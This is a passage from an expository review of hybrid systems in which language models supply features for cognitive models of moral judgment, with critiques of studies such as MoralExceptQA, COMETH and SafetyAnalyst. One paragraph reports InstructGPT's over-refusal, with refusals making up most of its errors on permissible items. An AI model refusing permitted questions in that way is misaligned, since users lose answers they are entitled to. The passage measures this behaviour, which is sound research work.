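Every equation so far takes numbers as input. The bargaining equation needs an offer and a compensation, and the rule learner needs the size of each group. Researchers either write these numbers into the items or ask a separate group of people for them, so the equations work only on cases that someone has prepared. Murthy and colleagues describe this as one limit of cognitive models and suggest that language models could turn ordinary text into the features the equations need. In this hybrid design, a language model extracts the features and a separate cognitive model computes the judgment.

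In one case from the 2024 paper by Kwon and colleagues, a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbor's house. The researchers decide which features matter, here the offer and the cost of undoing the damage. They send GPT-4 the story with a question about each feature, and a short program extracts the number from each reply and enters it into the bargaining equation. If GPT-4 puts the damage at $2,000, and dollars are converted to units of value as before, by raising them to the power 0.25, the offer is worth 5.6 and the damage 6.7. With b at 2 and g at 0.4, the chance of approval is then 4%.

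GPT-4 supplies a dollar estimate but doesn't judge whether breaking the windows is wrong. The estimate still has a large effect, since a reply of $200 would have raised the chance of approval to 32%. Asking for an estimate instead of a verdict lets anyone look up the number, see that it is too low, and correct it.

### Walking a language model through the questions

Before anyone built such a hybrid for moral judgment, Jin and colleagues tried a simpler way of combining language models with moral psychology. Their 2022 test set, MoralExceptQA, has 66 items about queues, 54 about Hank and his neighbor, and 28 about a rule they invented, which bans cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The reason for the ban is either that the splash would ruin the art in a nearby tent or that the noise would distract the children there. About 70% of people would allow a girl to cannonball to escape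 a bee. Only 32% would allow it for a child who was too small to make much noise but whose splash would still reach the art.

Their prompting method, MoralCoT, has the language model answer a series of questions before it gives a verdict: whether the action breaks a rule, what the rule is for, who will be worse or better off and by how much, and whether the gains outweigh the losses. Each prompt includes the model's earlier answers. The language model still makes the final judgment, so this is not a hybrid.

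The questions made InstructGPT more lenient but not much more accurate. The share of its errors that were refusals fell from 99% to 67%, while its accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. Its answers to the intermediate questions were often poor, and it scored slightly below random guessing on the purpose of the rule. When Jin and colleagues asked how much someone would have to be paid to accept damage to their property, its average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.77, compared with 0.71 for more general actions. If the logarithms are to base ten, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 60. An equation that used those estimates would have been unlikely to predict moral judgments well.

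### Three hybrids

By 2024, GPT-4 was much better at interpreting text. In their first experiment, Kwon and colleagues used its March 2023 version to build three hybrid models for the same test set.

In the first hybrid, GPT-4 read all the items about one rule, listed the information that mattered most, such as whether someone was threatening Hank's son, and chose a format for each answer, such as yes or no. It then filled in the values for each item in a separate conversation, and a linear regression weighted them to predict the percentage of people who approved. The second hybrid replaced GPT-4's list with the features psychologists used in the original studies. The third used the psychologists' features and their equations, except for the pool rule, which had no equation, so it again used a regression.

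The table compares the hybrids with language models that gave the verdict themselves. F1 combines performance on permissible and impermissible items, so always answering no scores only 46. The average error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual share of people who approved.

| | F1 | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 0.38 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
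| GPT-4 | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| Hybrid 1: GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Hybrid 2: psychologists' features, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Hybrid 3: psychologists' features and equations | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People's feature ratings, psychologists' equations | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

An earlier workshop version by Kwon and colleagues advertised a gain of 20 points in F1 over the previous best result. That result was InstructGPT's with MoralCoT, and nearly all of the gain disappears when the comparison is with GPT-4 alone. The hybrids' verdicts are no better than GPT-4's. (The moral questions that had helped InstructGPT made GPT-4 worse, for reasons the paper doesn't explore.)

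The error in the predicted percentages fell from 0.29 to about 0.10, but this is less impressive than it looks, because much of GPT-4's 0.29 could come from certainty alone. If 70% of people approve of something and a language model says yes with complete certainty, its verdict is right but its error is still 0.30. In the 2022 paper, the baseline that always answers no has an average error of 0.26, but its other scores imply that it actually predicted about 50% for every item. The items are therefore about 0.26 from 50% on average. Since an item's distance from 50% and its distance from the nearer end of the scale add up to 0.50, a program that always gave the majority's verdict with complete certainty would have an average error of about 0.24, not much lower than GPT-4's 0.29.

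Much of the hybrids' advantage may therefore come from having learned that people disagree. The paper reports no control for this. A simple one would be to fit a regression to GPT-4's own verdicts, so that "yes" became, say, 75% and "no" became 25%. For the girl and the bee, that would cut the error from 0.30 to 0.05 without extracting any features.

The hybrids may also have been tested on the same items used to fit them. Kwon and colleagues describe training the regressions on human judgments and mention no held-out items, whereas GPT-4 by itself had no such training. This could matter with so few items, since four random predictors would explain, on average, 15% of the variance in a regression on the 28 pool items. The problem is smaller for the property equation, which has only two parameters.

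GPT-4 and the hybrids may not have been scored on the same items. The hybrids' accuracies correspond exactly to 105 and 106 right answers out of 126, and no whole number of right answers out of 148 gives either accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy corresponds to 499 right answers over four rounds of all 148 items. The paper doesn't mention leaving out 22 items. Because the items may differ, the small differences between GPT-4 and the hybrids are very weak evidence that either is more accurate.

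The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-4 could extract useful features from these stories, and that a short formula can turn those features into roughly the right percentages for the items it was fitted to. Kwon and colleagues fitted the formula to each of the three sets separately, so the experiment provides no evidence that it would work for a new rule.

### When better estimates make a worse model

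The model in the last row of the table uses people's own ratings of the features, and it does better than every hybrid. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's estimates are too accurate. Its figures for the cost of repairing the neighbor's property were close to the true costs, whereas people often guessed too high. The equation was developed to describe people, so its inputs should be people's own estimates, including the mistaken ones. If people think new windows cost $4,000 and refuse the stranger's offer partly for that reason, a hybrid that correctly prices them at $2,000 will predict too much approval.

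The advantage in verdicts is only five items out of 126, which is weak evidence by itself. The fishing story supports the same explanation, though, because GPT-4's estimates followed the stated threshold, while people's estimates began to fall before it.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of compensation used in the question. In the original property study, compensation was what people would demand for letting someone do this to their own home. Kwon and colleagues define it as the cost of reversing the damage. Washing dog poop off the front steps costs almost nothing, but the owner might want a good deal of money for putting up with it. People who "overestimate" the cost of a repair may be including some of that money.

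A hybrid meant to predict people's judgments could use the language model's prediction of what a typical person would estimate, or of what most owners would accept. This requires a different skill, knowledge of people's errors and feelings, which InstructGPT lacked in 2022. Newer models that are better at arithmetic won't necessarily have it. A hybrid meant to give good advice should presumably keep the accurate repair cost.

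### Learning the contexts from people

Hybrids also need a list of features, but psychologists have studied only a few kinds of case closely enough to provide one. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to get the list from human answers. They wrote 300 one-sentence scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, such as stealing or practicing euthanasia. About 17 of their 101 participants judged each scenario, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support".

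The COMETH system first groups the scenarios for one action by how people answered. For example, thefts that nearly everyone blamed go into one group, and thefts that divided people go into another. A language model then reads the groups, names features typical of each, such as "food for family", and checks every scenario for every feature. Finally, COMETH fits a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common answer.

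Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority of people about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the same language models asked directly. Their detailed results don't support the 30% figure. Averaged over three language models and five prompts, the direct answers matched 44% of the time and COMETH's matched 59%. The 44% is also unreliable, because Llama 3.1 8B often answered in the wrong format, and these answers seem to have been counted as matches. With one prompt, all of its answers about euthanasia had the wrong format, and its reported match rate was 100%.

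Qwen3-Next-80B always used the right format, so it allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows the share of scenarios on which each method matched the majority, averaged over prompts.

| | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
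| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| All six | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better on three actions and worse on the other three. It may not need to read the scenarios closely to succeed on the first three. If people support most killings in defense of others, a program that always answers "support" will do well on that action, and COMETH can learn this from human answers, which Qwen doesn't have. The paper doesn't report how well such a program would do.

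Morlat and colleagues held out two scenarios at a time when fitting the weights. But the groups, and the features named from them, came from people's answers to all 50 scenarios, so the held-out scenarios were not entirely new to the system. Without fitted weights, the match rates typically fell to between a third and a half of their former level, so COMETH depends heavily on human data as well as on the language model's reading.

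The features can mislead a reader who takes them as an explanation of people's judgments. In the paper's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night, and 59% of people support him. The feature list includes "armed attacker", although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger is armed or attacking anyone. COMETH still assigned the scenario to the right group, but a reader would conclude from the features that people approved of shooting an armed man.

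### From a story to a plan

In some hybrids, the language model writes a small program instead of filling in a few numbers. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* tests this on the game show with the trophies. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code that describes the course, the rules and the contestant's moves. A planning program then works out the most efficient route to each trophy, and Bayes' rule turns the observed moves into a probability for each goal.

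In one story, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and the bronze is five steps south, and she walks four steps south. People infer that she wants the bronze, because otherwise she would have stopped at the silver. The hybrid gave the same answer, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored the silver when asked directly. Over 18 such stories, the correlation with people's answers was 0.93 for the hybrid, 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5.

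The hybrid's language model was GPT-3.5, which barely tracked people's answers when asked for a judgment directly, yet the hybrid matched them closely. We therefore can't infer from a hybrid's fit how its language model judges. We can't even infer that the language model judges badly, since it might reach human-like verdicts in its own way and also be good at translating cases into inputs for the cognitive model.

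The translator had a lot of help, because its prompt contained two or three solved examples from the same game, the researchers had already written the program that draws the maps, and the system discarded any code that failed to run. A successor, described in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), needs less preparation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash builds the model of the world and the agent from text and pictures, with one general prompt for several kinds of task. The system then infers goals, beliefs, or how difficult an agent finds different kinds of terrain. It matched people better than GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did. The match was significantly worse when Gemini built the same model but also did the inference itself, so the separate calculation helped.

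These systems don't give moral verdicts, but they could estimate the probability that Hank wanted someone dead, which is an input to the equation for trolley cases. But a planner needs a world in which it can count steps, and the story of the whistleblowing physician doesn't describe one. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* describes a way around this by having the language model itself propose the possible mental states and estimate how likely each action would be under them.

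In a moral case, that would bring the language model's own biases back into the judgment. Language models seem to assign malice a low prior probability, so a hybrid that took its prior from one could underestimate the probability that the physician acted maliciously, even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

### Features that nobody listed

An equation can't account for a feature it doesn't contain. When the stranger threatened Hank's son instead of offering money, 87% of people would let Hank paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter. The bargaining equation has only an offer and a compensation, so a researcher has to express the boy's life as a sum of money before applying the equation to this case. GPT-4's list of features did include the threat, which is a point in favor of letting a language model suggest features. Kwon and colleagues hope such suggestions will give psychologists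 new ideas to test.

A longer list is one response to the problem. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a filter that decides whether a chatbot should comply with a request. A language model lists everyone the reply might affect, along with each possible harm and benefit, how likely it is, how large, and how soon. A formula with 28 adjustable weights then adds everything up:

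harmfulness = sum over all effects of (type of action × likelihood × extent × timing)

with benefits counted as negative. On tests of whether a request is unsafe, the filter had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with less than 0.72 for existing filters.

Under the fitted weights, it takes about 13 benefits to cancel one comparable harm. This ratio doesn't show how people morally weigh benefits against harms, because Li and colleagues fitted the weights to labels on 500 requests, half of them harmful, and not to anyone's judgments of right and wrong. The score is also a sum, so a language model that lists twice as many victims will roughly double it. The language models in the study differed in how much they listed, and weights fitted to one model's lists may not suit another's.

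A different response is to build a new cognitive model for each case. Kwon and colleagues point out that most moral situations have no tested equation, and that nobody knows how to choose automatically among those that exist. For questions about what someone wants or believes, *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model propose a small Bayesian model and add further mental states or earlier events when the answer remains uncertain. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning in general, but acknowledges that it is far from clear whether the approach can become as flexible as people. A further risk in moral cases is that a system that can invent a new equation for every story can fit almost any set of verdicts, unless it has to choose the equation before it sees people's verdicts.

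Researchers could test for missing features by adding a detail to a story that changes none of the listed ones. For example, the story could say that the neighbor's baby is asleep under one of the windows Hank is about to break. The offer and the cost of the glass would stay the same, so the hybrid would still predict 4% approval for a $1,000 offer and 85% for a $100,000 offer. People's approval would presumably fall sharply in the $100,000 case, and a language model asked directly would probably take the baby into account too.

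## Does a language model resemble any individual person, or only the average?

The hybrids built on Hank's case and the queues predict what share of people will approve of an act, which may not match any individual's judgment. Suppose that killing one person would save n others, and that each of 100 people disapproves until n reaches a personal threshold. If 27 of them have a threshold of 5 or lower, 50 have one of 50 or lower, and 73 have one of 500 or lower, then average approval rises smoothly from 27% to 50% to 73% as n goes from 5 to 50 to 500. The average follows the logarithmic curve for the value of lives, but each person switches from no to yes at a single threshold.

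A language model that approves 27%, 50% and 73% of the time at 5, 50 and 500 lives matches the group's approval rates exactly. Any difference from individual members appears only when its answers to the three questions are compared with each other. Anyone in the group who approves at 5 lives also approves at 50 and 500. If the language model answers each question independently, 27% of its sets of three answers will contain a reversal, such as approving at 5 and refusing at 500, that no member of the group would produce.

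A language model can also resemble individual people without matching the group average. A model that always refuses below 50 lives and always approves at 50 or more answers exactly as some of these people do. But it misses the group's percentages by 27, 50 and 27 points, so a comparison of averages would rank it far below the model that resembles nobody.

### Giving each person their own parameters

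Researchers can estimate a cognitive model's parameters separately for each person and check how well they predict that person's other answers, but each person gives few answers. In the original set of 24 CNI dilemmas, acting does more good than harm in 12, and C is estimated by comparing a person's answers to those 12 with their answers to the other 12. The standard error of that estimate can be as high as 0.20, while group averages of C range only from 0.13 to 0.27. In a discussion on Minds Online, the CNI model's developers accepted that 24 dilemmas were too few for fitting individuals.

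Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski (2020) therefore extended the set to 48 dilemmas, which lowers the maximum standard error of C to about 0.14. In four studies with 723 people, they compared individuals' scores with traits such as psychopathy and empathic concern. A later study of 195 people, which Gawronski and Ng also review, tested reliability and found that C and N were much more stable over a month than I. This is partly because a person's answers give inconsistent estimates of I even within one session. The internal consistency of I, which would be 1 if all the items measured the same thing without error, was 0.53 in the first session and 0.37 in the second, compared with about 0.7 or higher for C and N. C and N can therefore support some conclusions about an individual, but I provides little information.

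A hierarchical model reduces the noise by estimating the individuals and the population together. In a simple version, each person's estimate is a compromise:

estimate = w × (person's own value) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

"Spread" is the true standard deviation between people, and "error" is the standard error of one person's value. If the group average of C is 0.2, the spread is 0.15 and the error is 0.14, then w is 0.53. Someone whose answers give a C of 0.5 gets an estimate of 0.36, because a value that far above the average is probably partly due to chance.

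Adding a language model to such an analysis as one more participant assumes that it belongs to the same population as the humans, which is what the study is supposed to test. Because of that assumption, the formula would raise a language model's C from 0 to 0.09, nearly halfway to the human average. It is safer to estimate the human population first, without the language model.

Shrinking toward one average also makes little sense if people fall into distinct types. A mixture model allows for this:

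P(answers) = sum over types of (share of the type) × P(answers | type)

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer looked for types among 787 people who had judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. The participants then read how two fictional participants had answered and criticized each other, and decided whose work should be approved for payment. Four types described these decisions better than two or three did, and there may be more, since the researchers tried no more than four. The deontologists, 54% of the sample, sided against every sacrifice, and the utilitarians, 22%, sided with every sacrifice. Another 10% rejected the sacrifice when the death was the means of saving the five but accepted it when the death was a side effect. The remaining 14% did not lean strongly either way on sacrifice but thought that people have a duty to help strangers at their own expense.

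If everyone in the first three types followed their type perfectly, 25% of them would accept the sacrifice as a means and 37% as a side effect. About one in eight of them would base their whole answer on that distinction, and the rest would ignore it. An equation fitted to the averages would instead attribute to everyone a mild concern about using people as means.

### Turning up the temperature

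To compare this kind of variation with a language model's, a researcher has to decide what counts as one person. The easiest choice is one run, but every run uses the same weights, so runs vary only because the program samples tokens at random. If a run includes several questions in one conversation, earlier answers may influence later ones, which could make the run look a little like an individual with its own views.

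Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tried to make runs of a language model vary as much as people do. They used stories about rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, one rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the opposite. In the study, 115 people and 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B rated such cases on a seven-point scale.

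For each language model, Nunes and colleagues tried ten temperatures and kept the one at which the spread of its answers came closest to people's. The best setting was 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.8 for GPT-4o. Even at its best temperature, each model's answers varied less than people's. The average standard deviation was 1.16 for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.70 for both Gemini Pro and Llama. The shortfall was not statistically significant for Gemini Pro and Llama, but their variance was only a little over a third of people's. Some models gave the same answer to some cases every time. More than a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were discarded, mostly for failed attention checks, perhaps because such a high temperature makes its output erratic.

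The models matched people's average ratings much better. Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories that the models could not have seen in training. People gave the rule's wording slightly less weight in these stories than in the old ones, which the researchers had not predicted, and all four language models shifted in the same direction. In a second set of models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.91, but the spread of the models' ratings was again too small.

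Even if the runs had matched the spread of human answers perfectly, that would not have made each run resemble a person. Suppose half of a group judges only by a rule's wording and the other half only by its purpose. Half say that the visitor in new shoes broke the rule, and the other half say that the barefoot visitor did, so each person faults exactly one visitor. A language model that answers yes to each question half the time, independently, has the same spread on each case. But in a quarter of its runs both visitors are judged to have broken the rule, and in another quarter neither is. The temperature controls how much the answers vary, but it can't make a run apply the same view of rules across cases.

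### Personas, councils and borrowed values

Another option is to assign each run a persona, such as an age and a gender. A third is to treat different language models as different people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tried both in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to disguise their source. For each dilemma, they compared about 32 commenters' verdicts with the same number from a language model. The gap is the difference between the share of commenters' verdicts that were "acceptable" and the share of the model's.

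The average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Claude models. It was smallest, at 0.22, for a council that pooled verdicts from all the models tested. The dilemmas range almost evenly from those that split the commenters in half to those on which they all agree. A coin toss, which does badly where people agree, would therefore have an average gap of about 0.26. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would do badly where people disagree, and its average gap would be 0.25. OpenAI's models behaved more like the majority program. They came close to people on the clear cases, but their gap rose to about 0.34 on the most divisive ones, where they often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

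Random sampling alone can reduce the gap. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the study that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.34 to 0.25, although the model's underlying judgments of the dilemmas were the same at both settings.

Personas did not help. Russo and colleagues tried one version that drew ages and genders from what commenters had disclosed, and another that estimated age, gender and political leaning from the other forums commenters used. Both did slightly worse than OpenAI's models without personas. Wu and Dreher also found that personas had only weak effects in the whistleblower study. This is unsurprising, because a demographic persona can reproduce only the differences that the language model associates with a group. For example, two 40-year-old women who disagree about a dilemma would get the same prompt.

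Personas made of values worked much better. People's explanations drew on a wider range of values than the language models'. The ten most common values made up 35% of the mentions in people's explanations and 82% in the models'. Russo and colleagues counted how often commenters invoked each of 60 values on each topic. For every answer, they drew a few values at random in proportion to those counts and told the language model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, which is close to the smallest gap that could be expected with only 32 answers per dilemma.

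The preprint reports a gap of just 5 points on the most divided dilemmas, which is hard to explain. Even if a language model's chance of approving exactly matched the share of commenters who approved, its approval rate across 32 independent answers would differ from that share by about 7 points on average. The researchers may have calculated the 5-point gap differently from their other figures.

However, this success applies only to groups. Each set of values is used for only one answer, so no simulated commenter judges more than one dilemma. To simulate an individual, a researcher would have to keep the same values across many dilemmas and check whether the answers fit together as one person's do. The council's members do have lasting tendencies, but there are only ten members, and models trained on similar text may share the same tendencies.

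### Training on people's choices

The most direct way to build a counterpart of a person is to train a language model further on individuals' choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of the same name, trained on psychology experiments, as a foundation model of human cognition. Schröder and colleagues tested this model on reworded moral items.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on its way to becoming a model of behavior without cognition. Centaur includes no mechanisms for how people think, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. This is a good reason not to treat it as an explanation of moral judgment, but it matters less for prediction. If a system can predict a person's next answer, its accuracy is a useful target for cognitive models even if it can't explain the answer, because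 a cognitive model that predicts much worse must be missing something.

But Centaur is meant to model cognition in general, and the evidence about its moral judgments, which comes from the test with reworded items, concerns averages. To test whether it can predict individuals, researchers could give it a person's answers to 24 of the CNI dilemmas and have it predict the other 24. If its predictions were no better than those based on other people's average answers, the extra training would have produced a better model of the average person but not of individuals. A harder comparison would be with a CNI model fitted to the same person's first 24 answers.

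### One point among many people

Fitting a cognitive model to one language model yields one set of parameters, which can describe that language model's moral judgments with a given prompt and temperature. Even with many runs, those parameters can't show how much language models differ from one another.

Wu and Deng's three language models looked unlike people because their I values fell outside the human range, but that range covers only the averages of whole groups. Individuals vary more, and someone who refuses every action has an I of 1. Since each language model answered 48 dilemmas at a temperature of zero, the natural comparison is with individuals, such as the 723 who each got one score in the studies by Körner and colleagues. That comparison can also mislead, because individual scores for I are so noisy that they would cover a wide range even if people hardly differed, and almost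 any language model would then fall inside it.

Checking each parameter separately isn't enough either. Suppose half of a group has a C of 0.5 and an N of 0.1, and the other half has a C of 0.1 and an N of 0.5. A language model with 0.3 on both would match the group's average on each parameter without resembling anyone in the group.

A better comparison would measure the distance from the language model's full set of parameters to the nearest person's, and do the same for every person in the sample. If the language model's distance is typical, it is about as close to an individual as people usually are, rather than in a gap between them. The people and the language model would need to answer the same question about the same dilemmas, and the cognitive model would need to be fitted to each of them separately. Among hundreds of people, one may be close by chance, so the researcher should then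 use the nearest person's parameters to predict the language model's answers to new dilemmas. If those predictions are about as accurate as they are for that person's own new answers, the language model resembles an individual, at least on dilemmas of this kind.
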